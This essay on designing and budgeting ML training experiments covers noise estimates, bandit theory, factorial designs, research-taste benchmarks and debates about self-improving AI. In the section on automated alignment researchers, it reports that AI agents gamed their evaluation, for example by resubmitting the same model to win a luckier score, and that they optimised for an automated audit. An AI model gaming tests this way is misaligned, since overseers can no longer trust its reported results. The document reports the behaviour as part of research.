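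Researchers often report an error margin that accounts only for the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), had such a margin of 3.4 points either way on a test of 1,000 questions. Repeating the training with different random seeds produced variation roughly twice as large. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect.

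The safety-training team should find out which source of variation is larger before trying to reduce either. With 5,000 requests and an unsafe rate of 30%, the choice of requests adds a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, less than the 1 point from training, so more requests would help little. With 500 requests, it adds 2 points, and writing more requests takes far less time than another run.

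Noise matters little when effects are large. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a model of 0.5 billion parameters, with three runs of each. The differences were 7 to 12 times the noise, and the worst run of the better method beat the best run of the other on all four measures. One run of each would have shown a difference that large, but the researchers needed repeat runs to measure the noise and be sure of this.

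None of these figures is for rates of unsafe answers, so a safety team has to measure the noise in its own. Three repeats of one recipe give a poor estimate, since the true noise could be six times the estimate. The team can run each of ten recipes twice and combine the differences between the two runs of each recipe, which measures the noise and tests the recipes at the same time. Sengupta combined repeats of 16 recipes this way.

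### A costly study of a rare outcome

When each result is a success or a failure, how much a study can show is limited by the number of whichever outcome is rarer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how severe this limit can be. The trial compared 77 laboratory novices who had AI models with 76 who didn't. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

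Only nine people completed all three, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 150 people would have given the trial 90% power. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was closer but still far too high. At the 6.6% success rate the trial found without AI, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a doubling of the rate itself, to 13.2%, with 80% power would take roughly 320 people in each group, over four times as many as took part.

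The researchers also combined all five of the trial's laboratory tasks, including two outside the main outcome, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or reducing it by a quarter. A company that would add safeguards only if AI doubled the success rate couldn't decide from this estimate.

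Partial progress was more informative than completion. The AI group had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The researchers planned some of these measures in advance, but they chose the combined model after seeing how few people had finished, so its estimate of 1.42 deserves less weight than a planned result would.

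Before a long study with a rare outcome, a team should calculate its power at a success rate well below the one it expects. Here the researchers expected almost three times the actual rate, even after consulting experts and doing some pilot testing. They suggest larger pilots or more time for participants. Recording intermediate steps takes fewer resources and also works for AI agents. If an agent almost never completes an attack, the team can still compare how far it gets.

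### Repeating a run or trying another candidate

Every repeat uses a run that could have tested something new. A team that can run 12 pilots could test 12 candidates once, six candidates twice or four candidates three times, then keep the one with the best average result. The table shows that candidate's expected quality, again in standard deviations above the mean. It ignores any difference between pilots and full runs.

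| Noise compared with the spread of true effects | 12 candidates once | 6 candidates twice | 4 candidates three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Equal | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Twice | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Three times | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Trying new candidates is better than repeating runs until the noise is about twice the spread. The safety-training team, with noise of 1 point and a spread of 4, is in the top row. Many teams repeat runs to be rigorous when they would find something better by testing another idea.

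Running each candidate once is enough only if the team just wants the best candidate it can find. If it also has to show that the candidate beats the current recipe, or by how much, it needs repeats, partly because the highest of 12 noisy scores usually overstates the winner's true effect. A sensible compromise is to test many candidates once and then repeat only the leaders.

### How reliably any method can find the best option

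Statisticians have studied this compromise under the name *best-arm identification*. The "arms" are the levers of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The player has a fixed number of pulls, chooses each one after seeing the earlier results, and names the best machine at the end. The player is judged only on that final choice, so low payouts along the way don't count against them.

The difficulty depends on how far each option is behind the best. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the gap between the best option and option *i*, the standard measure of difficulty is

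H = Σ 1 ÷ Δ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>

where the sum covers every option except the best. The number of runs a team needs grows in proportion to H. Near-ties dominate the sum. Suppose the noise is 1 point, and of the team's 16 candidates, three are 1 point behind the best and the other 12 are 4 points behind. Measuring gaps in units of noise, the three close rivals contribute 3 to H and the other 12 together contribute only 0.75. If the close rivals were half a point behind, they would contribute 12, and the team would need more than three times as many runs.

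Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed a method called Successive Rejects. It divides the budget into phases, gives every surviving option the same number of runs in each phase, and drops the worst option at the end. With *K* options and *n* runs, they proved that

probability of a wrong choice ≤ ½*K*(*K* − 1) × exp(−(*n* − *K*) ÷ (*L* × H<sub>2</sub>))

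Here *L* grows slowly with the number of options and is about 2.9 for 16 options. H<sub>2</sub>, which is closely related to H, is the largest value of *i* ÷ Δ<sub>(i)</sub><sup>2</sup> when the options are ordered from best to worst. The chance of a mistake therefore falls exponentially as the budget grows, but slowly when other options are nearly as good as the best one.

They also proved that no method can do much better on every problem. This holds even for a player who knows all the true payouts but doesn't know which machine has which. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, sharpened the limit. For any method that doesn't know H in advance, there is at least one problem on which, leaving out constants,

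probability of a wrong choice ≥ exp(−*n* ÷ (log(*K*) × H))

Many researchers had expected a limit of exp(−*n* ÷ H). The extra log(*K*), about 2.8 for 16 options, arises because the budget is fixed and the team doesn't know how hard the problem is. It would not apply to a team that could keep going until it was confident.

These formulas give no usable percentages for a handful of runs. With 16 options, Carpentier and Locatelli's theorem applies only with at least roughly 145,000 runs. The upper bound for Successive Rejects is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless the number of runs is well above the number of options. With three full runs and no prior reason to favour one candidate over another, the team has only a 3 in 16 chance of trying the best one.

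The theory's lower limits apply to methods that don't know which option is which, whereas a team with forecasts has some information about that. If the forecasts are good, the team can do better on average than these limits suggest, though it will do worse when they are wrong. The theory also treats all wrong choices as equally bad. When the best option is hard to identify because several are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so a team that settles for a candidate half a point behind the best has no reason to spend another two months finding out which is better.

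*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) came close to the limit with a method called *sequential halving*. A team using it splits its budget equally between rounds, tests every surviving candidate equally often in each round, and then drops the worse half. The method's error bound is within a doubly logarithmic factor (the logarithm of a logarithm) of the lower limit, and that factor grows extremely slowly.

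For 16 candidates and 64 pilots, it works like this:

| Round | Candidates | Pilots of each | Total pilots of each survivor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

If the team keeps the results from earlier rounds, it can detect a difference between the last two candidates as small as about 1.0 times the noise. Dividing the 64 pilots equally would give each candidate only four, and the smallest difference the team could detect would be 2.0 times the noise.

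At 26 hours each, 64 pilots take about ten weeks, which leaves exactly enough time for two full runs. Whether the pilots are worth giving up a third full run depends on how noisy they are. Repeating a pilot reduces the noise, but doesn't correct for candidates that rank differently at full size. If a single pilot of each candidate already ranks them about as well as pilots can, the later rounds waste more than seven weeks.

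Audibert and colleagues note that when only two candidates are left, testing both equally often is optimal.

### Testing several changes in the same runs

Changing one thing at a time, as Hugging Face did, uses runs inefficiently. To test seven changes this way, a team needs eight runs, one with the current recipe and one with each change. The estimate of each change's effect then uses only two of the eight runs.

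In a *factorial design*, each run combines several changes, and every run contributes to every estimate. Eight runs are enough for seven changes, A to G:

| Run | Changes switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | D, E, F |
| 2 | A, F, G |
| 3 | B, E, G |
| 4 | A, B, D |
| 5 | C, D, G |
| 6 | A, C, E |
| 7 | B, C, F |
| 8 | All seven |

To estimate the effect of A, the team subtracts the average of the four runs without it (1, 3, 5 and 7) from the average of the four runs with it (2, 4, 6 and 8). Each of the other changes is on in two runs of each group, so its effect cancels. The team can estimate the effects of the other six changes in the same way, using the same eight runs.

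An eight-run factorial design estimates each effect by comparing two averages of four runs. Each average has a variance of σ<sup>2</sup>/4, so their difference has a variance of σ<sup>2</sup>/2. Testing one change at a time compares single runs, which gives a variance of 2σ<sup>2</sup>, four times as much. To match the factorial design, a team testing one change at a time would have to do each of its eight runs four times, for a total of 32. With eight pilot runs and noise of 1 point, the factorial design could detect effects of 2 points instead of 4.

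The drawback is that an extra effect from combining two changes can look like the effect of a third, which statisticians call *aliasing*. Suppose B and D produce an extra gain of 4 points when both are on. They are both on only in runs 4 and 8, which also include A. A therefore looks 2 points better than it is, and the team can't detect the mistake from the eight results. Repeating the runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove the error. Adding eight runs with every switch reversed removes it. In the new runs, B and D are on together only when A is off, so the two errors cancel.

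With fewer changes, eight runs can be chosen so that the joint effects of two changes don't distort the estimates for single ones. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used this design to test four additions to a coding agent in eight of the 16 possible combinations. The combination predicted to be best from these estimates wasn't among the eight, so the researchers added it.

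### Whether changes to language models add up

Factorial designs work best when changes have independent effects, which is only partly true in language-model training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much various improvements reduce the computing needed to train a small model. Multiplying the gains from separate tests predicted a 21.7-fold reduction for all the improvements together, but the actual reduction was 7.9-fold. A team that tests changes separately and then adopts all the ones that helped should expect a smaller combined gain than the separate tests predict.

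Sengupta's study is a direct example of the factorial alternative. He tested five published improvements to a small language model in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, and ran each combination twice. In this design, a joint effect of two changes can't distort the estimate for a single change, though a joint effect of four can. The average effects on the loss, where lower is better, were:

| Change | Average effect on the loss |
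|---|---|
| Splitting some layers into many small "expert" networks, of which only a few are active at a time | −0.098 |
| Muon, a different method for adjusting parameters | −0.051 |
| Replacing most attention layers, which let the model look back at earlier text, with a running memory | −0.037 |
| Extra normalisation, which keeps values inside the model within a steady range | −0.019 |
| A gate on the output of the attention layers | +0.002 |

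The estimates have a standard error of about 0.0013. Spreading the same 32 runs evenly over the original recipe and five versions with one change each would have roughly tripled their variance.

Adding only the gate to the original recipe lowered the loss by 0.019, about five times the noise, so a team testing one change at a time would have had good reason to adopt it. Averaged over combinations with the other improvements, however, it didn't help. An interaction with Muon may explain the difference. If joint effects of three changes are small, the gate lowers the loss by about 0.010 in models without Muon and raises it by about 0.013 in models with it. The design can't confirm this, because a joint effect of three other changes would produce the same pattern.

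Even so, the team shouldn't conclude that it can drop the gate. The best of the 16 combinations included all five changes, and Sengupta didn't run the version with only the other four changes. Factorial estimates average over many recipes, but the team will ship only one, so it should finish by testing that one.

Repeating the combinations also mattered. With only one run of each, Sengupta had to guess the noise from the spread of the estimated effects, and the guess was nearly six times too high, which would have hidden the benefit of the extra normalisation. His results come from one small model and one collection of text, and the version with expert networks had about three times as many parameters in total, so the results don't show which changes a large model needs.

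For the safety-training team, some candidates can't share a run. Two versions of the artificial documents may be alternatives, and adding seven sets of documents at once could change the training mix so much that nothing else behaves normally. The effects also can't always add up, because the unsafe rate can't fall below zero. If it is 30%, seven changes that each cut it by 5 points can't cut it by 35 together. Changes of different kinds, such as a data filter, a new set of documents and a different learning rate, are better suited to sharing a run.

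Factorial designs can help even with three full runs. The team already has one result for its current recipe. It can run A with B, A with C, and B with C instead of testing each change separately. It then estimates A's effect by comparing the average of the two runs with A to the average of the B-with-C run and the current recipe. This halves the variance and lowers the detectable effect from 4.0 points to 2.8, just under the team's threshold. But if B and C partly duplicate each other, the estimate will overstate A's effect, by 1.5 points for a duplication of 3 points.

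### Starting several runs from one checkpoint

Many experiments change only the last part of training. These can all start from the same *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a partly trained model, so the team runs the shared part of training only once.

The Allen Institute for AI relies heavily on short tests that start from a partly trained model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how its researchers tested mathematics data on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. In each test, called a *microanneal*, they trained the model on a small set of mathematics text mixed with a similar amount of general text, and lowered the learning rate to zero as in the final stage of a real run. The 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than three full runs of that stage would have used. Training 19 models from scratch to the same point would have taken 76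 trillion tokens.

Some effects in the tests were very large. Before the extra training, the model correctly answered 28.5% of a sample of 200 school mathematics problems. Training on problems with solutions written as code lowered this to 25%, while training on the same material rewritten in ordinary language raised it to 65.5%. Smaller differences are harder to trust. Using two copies of another dataset gave 66% and using four gave 65%, but with so few test problems, chance in which ones were sampled is enough to give each score a standard deviation of more than 3 points.

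For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues made the procedure more systematic. A standard microanneal used 5 billion tokens from the new source and 5 billion of web text, and they compared it with one on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Without that comparison, they might have credited the new source with gains that any further training would bring. They used 80 microanneals to assess 25 sources of mathematics data and kept five of the sources.

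The team also tested how the sources worked together. They ran the whole stage five times, each time after enough promising sources had accumulated, on a new mix of 100 billion tokens. They then gave each resulting model a short round of instruction training to see whether the gains lasted. This is a practical way to handle changes whose separate gains don't add up, since it tests the actual combination without estimating every joint effect.

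Branches from one checkpoint share its training history. That makes comparisons between them more precise, but a result could depend on something peculiar to that checkpoint. The team can check for this by repeating its most important comparison from another checkpoint, if it has one. Branching also can't answer questions about early training, which is why O'Brien and colleagues had to train their filtered models from scratch.

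If the safety-training team's candidates can take effect in the last two weeks of an eight-week run, and the team has a week-six checkpoint of its current model, it can run 12 two-week branches from that checkpoint in the time of three full runs. Testing three candidates and the current recipe three times each would let the team detect differences of 2.3 points. It could instead test seven changes in a factorial design of eight branches, which would take 16 weeks and leave time for one full run of the best combination.

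## How far better judgement can replace runs

A team that can't do more runs can still choose them better and learn more from each one. Good forecasts save many runs compared with picking at random. Real teams don't pick at random, though, so the gain that matters in practice is from replacing a competent chooser with a better one.

*Research taste* is skill at picking problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure the last two. They express the result as a *compute multiplier*, which is how many times more computing a reference researcher would need to reach the same result. A researcher with a multiplier of 2 can do with one month of hardware what the reference researcher does with two.

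### How TasteVal works

For each of the eight tasks, a researcher gets one H100 GPU, 40 hours of computing on it, and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning, and making a model resist adversarial prompts. In one published example, which was left out of the test, the researcher trains a small model on 500 million tokens selected from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages.

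The researcher, human or AI, only describes experiments in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers without interpreting them, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. The researcher sees a score on validation data after each experiment, but the final score comes from hidden test data.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the reference. Most of the 20 AI models attempted every task six times.

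Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the multiplier by comparing two 40-hour runs at the lower of their final scores. If the expert finishes on a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes on a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, it is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. They average the multipliers with a geometric mean, so 2 and 0.5 cancel out. This comparison can't distinguish between models that are all far below the expert, or show how far a model goes beyond the expert's best score, so they also use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as references and convert the results to the expert's scale.

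### Less time for the same result

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
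| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

An average Opus 5.5 run did about as well in 17 hours as the best expert run did in 40, a comparison that somewhat favors people. An Opus 5.5 run also cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. But the confidence interval for Opus 5.5's advantage is wide, because there were only eight tasks and the advantage differed enormously between them. At the lower end of the interval, Opus 5.5 barely beats the expert.

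Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Both trends can be right, because progress within a run slows down. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.15 to a researcher's score, so an expert who scores 0.85 after 20 hours scores 1 after 40. A model that is always 0.15 ahead reaches 1 after 20 hours. Its multiplier is 2, although its final score after 40 hours is only 15% higher. The table roughly fits this pattern. Between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by about 0.15 for each doubling of the multiplier.

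The same arithmetic could explain much of the apparent acceleration. A score that doubles every 14.6 months rises by about 0.05 a month when it is near 1, but by only 0.014 a month when it is near 0.3. If the multiplier doubles with each 0.15 rise in the score, it would double about every three months when the score is near 1 and every ten or eleven months when it is near 0.3. The change of trend in December 2025 is statistically significant, but the test compares two straight lines with one, and a smooth curve might fit just as well. The three-month figure is therefore weak evidence that judgement itself has started to improve faster.

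The multiplier is still more useful for a team short of hardware time. If 2.3 applied to the safety-training team, its three full runs would be equivalent to about seven. The 14% matters more if a team mostly cares how good its final model is.

### What good choosers do

The strongest human experts measured the run-to-run spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. People usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, twice as many as Opus 5.5.

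The models probably did so well despite their careless habits partly because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with little noise in the scoring, where trying something new usually beats repeating a run. The same carelessness would do more damage in a noisy safety test.

Thinking for longer between experiments helped. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.97 at the middle one, and it passed the expert at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to produce 200,000 tokens of thought and text before it could idle during an experiment. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for ending a run, and it read more widely. It needed 1.38 times less computing than before but cost 53% more, and the interval for the improvement (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. For a team with two-month runs, the extra thinking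 would cost almost nothing compared with the runs themselves.

Models did not need to know the results in advance to choose better experiments. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, given the results that preceded each one. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. Predicting that each score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61, and noise made an average below about 0.21 impossible. The best models had closed half of that gap, and the error was falling by only about 0.05 a year.

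It did not require new ideas either. A model sorted 540 of the AI researchers' final submissions by originality. Most of the successful ones combined published components, some altered a component, and none contained an invented one. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs also found no inventions. The human submissions had none either, so their absence probably reflects what works in 40 hours on one chip as much as the limits of AI.

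Models did worse when they had to choose their own measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and no experts tried this version, so they might have struggled too. Opus 5.0 built its own tests from public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on held-out training data, and the results often predicted the real scores poorly. Safety teams are usually in this position, because they have no scoring script that measures whether a model is safe.

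Choosing the problem is a different skill, and models seem weaker at it. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Nobody ran the proposals, so these figures measure only agreement with experts, who may share the same mistakes.

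### When tries are cheap

The test closest to the safety-training team's work comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. They studied ten behaviours, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method was allowed about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, followed by tests of the behaviour and of general ability.

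Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten behaviours, they also beat an untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, because each human submitted one idea and never saw a result, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Even if 150 methods were all equally good, the top score would be more than 2.5 standard deviations of noise above the average. The agents seem to have understood this, since 26 of the 39 methods identified as cheating involved resubmitting the same model in the hope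 of a luckier score.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 searches from a human idea and 30 without one, and found no clear difference in the results. A search with 150 tries can recover from a poor start, so this finding doesn't show that human direction is worthless. With three tries, the result depends mostly on the starting point. The experiment shows that many quick runs can replace judgement about where to begin, but a team whose runs take months needs judgement that reduces the number of runs.

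In a further test, closer to real production, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agents had optimised for that audit, so the gap in real behaviour may be larger.

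### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Researchers disagree about how far better judgement can replace runs. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. That would provide 900 times as much thinking, while computing power grew only at its usual rate. Most named the time that experiments take as the main obstacle, and their estimates of overall progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times the normal pace. The table gives each person's estimate for the shortest period they considered, and how much faster they thought experimental work would go for two particular reasons.

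| Researcher | Overall pace | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | less than from removing all bugs | more than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 times | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster |

These interviews took place in March 2024, long before any model matched TasteVal's experts. The five people interviewed came from the interviewers' own networks, so they are not a representative sample, and their reasons are more useful than their numerical estimates. One argued that competent people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another pointed out that some methods fail in small models but work in large ones. For example, training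 on human ratings might not have improved GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-4.

Sceptics add that ideas get harder to find, so a fixed supply of experiments yields less over time even if a team uses it perfectly. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more waste and repetition as companies add agents and computing. Chen and colleagues saw some of this repetition on sycophancy, where 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach.

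Tom Davidson makes the opposite case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), after first putting the sceptics' argument in mathematical form. Let L be the amount of thinking, K the amount of computing and Y the pace of progress, all equal to 1 today. A standard formula from economics, with equal weight on both inputs, is

Y = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

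The parameter ρ measures how easily thinking and computing can replace each other. When ρ is below zero, progress can be at most 2<sup>1/|ρ|</sup> times as fast as today, however much thinking is available. Epoch AI has used an estimate of −0.4, which comes from American manufacturing. The table applies the formula with computing held fixed.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 900 times | Ceiling |
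|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | none |

The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 corresponds to values of ρ from about −1 to −0.07, so their guesses do little to settle the question. But the last three rows differ little with ten times the thinking, so a single team that adds a few good planners doesn't have to resolve the argument about ceilings.

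Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research, because they come from periods when the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than having smarter ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its average. Davidson also argues that experiments, rather than computing power, are the scarce input, and that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. He estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, but says he wrote the post quickly and could change his mind.

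A commenter under the post objects to the formula. Someone in a world with one slow AI researcher could use it to "prove" that unlimited researchers would make progress only a few times faster, which is absurd given how much faster the real field moves. The ceiling depends on assuming that thinking and computing are in balance today, and nobody has shown that they are.

The two sides disagree most clearly about large runs. A sceptic can accept that small experiments become more plentiful and still argue that progress depends on runs near the largest size, whose number is fixed. Davidson replies that the number of such runs has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is a good argument against the strongest version of the sceptic's claim, but total computing and the number of researchers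 both grew during that decade, which may have made up for the fall in large runs.

Small runs can replace large ones fairly well for choosing training data, but not for studying behaviour that small models don't show. So a team may reasonably agree with Davidson about one proposed experiment and with the sceptics about another.

### How fast judgement improves

The other disagreement is about whether judgement could improve fast enough to make up for fixed computing if better AI improves research and that research produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. If a 1% gain in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability makes research 0.8% more productive, the loop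 has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Earlier discoveries also make later ones easier or harder, which adds a second loop. Progress accelerates by itself only if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that for the loop between model capabilities and research productivity to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and list a shortage of computing for experiments among the things that could weaken it.

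That estimate left out research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn add using their finding that the multiplier doubles every 4.6 points on the index. Each point is therefore equivalent to about 15% more experimental computing. With taste included, progress would sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself for only the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

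The AI Futures Project argues that improving taste alone could make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into its model, with Kokotajlo's settings, the share of simulations in which this happens rose from 51% to 88%. They call these figures naive extrapolations. They also assume that picking problems improves as fast as designing experiments, and that results from one chip carry over to the largest laboratories. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped design TasteVal, so it isn't fully independent evidence for their view.

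### From 40 hours to six months

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in each 40-hour run. Twenty-four full runs of two months each would take the safety-training team four years. With three full runs, a result can change the team's next choice only twice, so the team can't use most of the skill that TasteVal measures.

Run length made little difference within the range Jaffe and Sherburn could check. When they stopped every run at 10 hours instead of 40, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. But 40 GPU-hours is 1/500 of what each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took, and nobody has measured a multiplier anywhere near that scale.

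People and models learn to judge which experiments are worthwhile by seeing how earlier ones turned out. If they learn from half-hour runs, they may pick up habits that fail on long ones, such as ignoring noise or trusting whichever test is most convenient. By the time a team has seen enough two-month results to correct those habits, its models and methods will have changed.

Safety work may suffer most. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so observing them reliably takes many long runs. They worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback comes quickly. Some mistakes may never produce feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to check, and that people and AI agents could miss the same systematic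 errors and become confident in an unsafe model.

For now, a team can most safely rely on a better chooser when picking pilots. A team that runs 17 one-day pilots gets enough results for skill in reacting to them to matter, and it loses only a day to a bad choice. The team can also test a chooser without using any hardware. It gives the chooser a list of 16 old pilots with the results hidden, reveals each result after the pilot is picked, and counts the picks needed to find the best one. Random picking takes 8.5 picks on average, so someone who needs about four, over several such lists, has a multiplier of roughly 2 relative to chance. The team can compare its own researchers with a model in the same way.

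## Stopping runs early and judging the choices afterwards

At any point during a run, a team can decide whether to stop by comparing the expected value of finishing with the expected value of using the remaining weeks for something else. The weeks already used shouldn't count in this comparison, because the team can't get them back either way.

Suppose a full eight-week run, like the one on the data filter, was worth 20.8 points, or 2.6 points per week. After four weeks, poor early results lower the expected value of finishing to 12 points. That is still 3 points for each of the four remaining weeks, more than the 2.6 a new run of the same kind would bring, so the team should finish. If the value had fallen to 8, finishing would bring only 2 points per week, and the team should stop, provided it can use the freed weeks. If only four weeks of the half-year are left, another full run won't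 fit, so the team should compare finishing with four weeks of pilots.

A team should sometimes stop a run that is going well, because an early result has already settled the question. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice this. It replayed recorded training runs on simulated GPUs, so every task had a known answer. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimizers (methods for adjusting a model's parameters) met a rule about speed and loss. Within half an hour, early results showed that eight of them couldn't pass. Opus 5.5 gave the right answer and kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time, but it ran all 50 available runs to the end, which took 19 hours. A careful schedule would have taken 4 hours.

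Across all nine tasks, eight models spent 22% of their GPU time on work that wasn't needed for the answer and left the GPUs idle for another 26%. Telling them to keep every GPU busy raised the share of unneeded work. A written plan worked much better: before starting any jobs, the agent listed which early results would make other jobs unnecessary, and a program then stopped those jobs. Together with better scheduling, this removed over 80% of the extra time across five models. Pakhomov and colleagues deliberately kept tasks on which agents wasted time, so the percentages don't measure waste in ordinary research.

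### Writing the rule before the run

A *stopping rule* is a condition, written before a run starts, under which the team will end the run early. Once the run is under way, the person who proposed it can explain away almost any bad reading, so the rule should name a date, a measurement, a threshold and the person who will stop the run.

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) describes two common rules for stopping runs early. Google's Vizier, a service for tuning models, can stop a run that falls behind the median of earlier runs at the same point in training. Other systems predict the rest of a run's learning curve and stop the run if it is unlikely to beat the best one so far.

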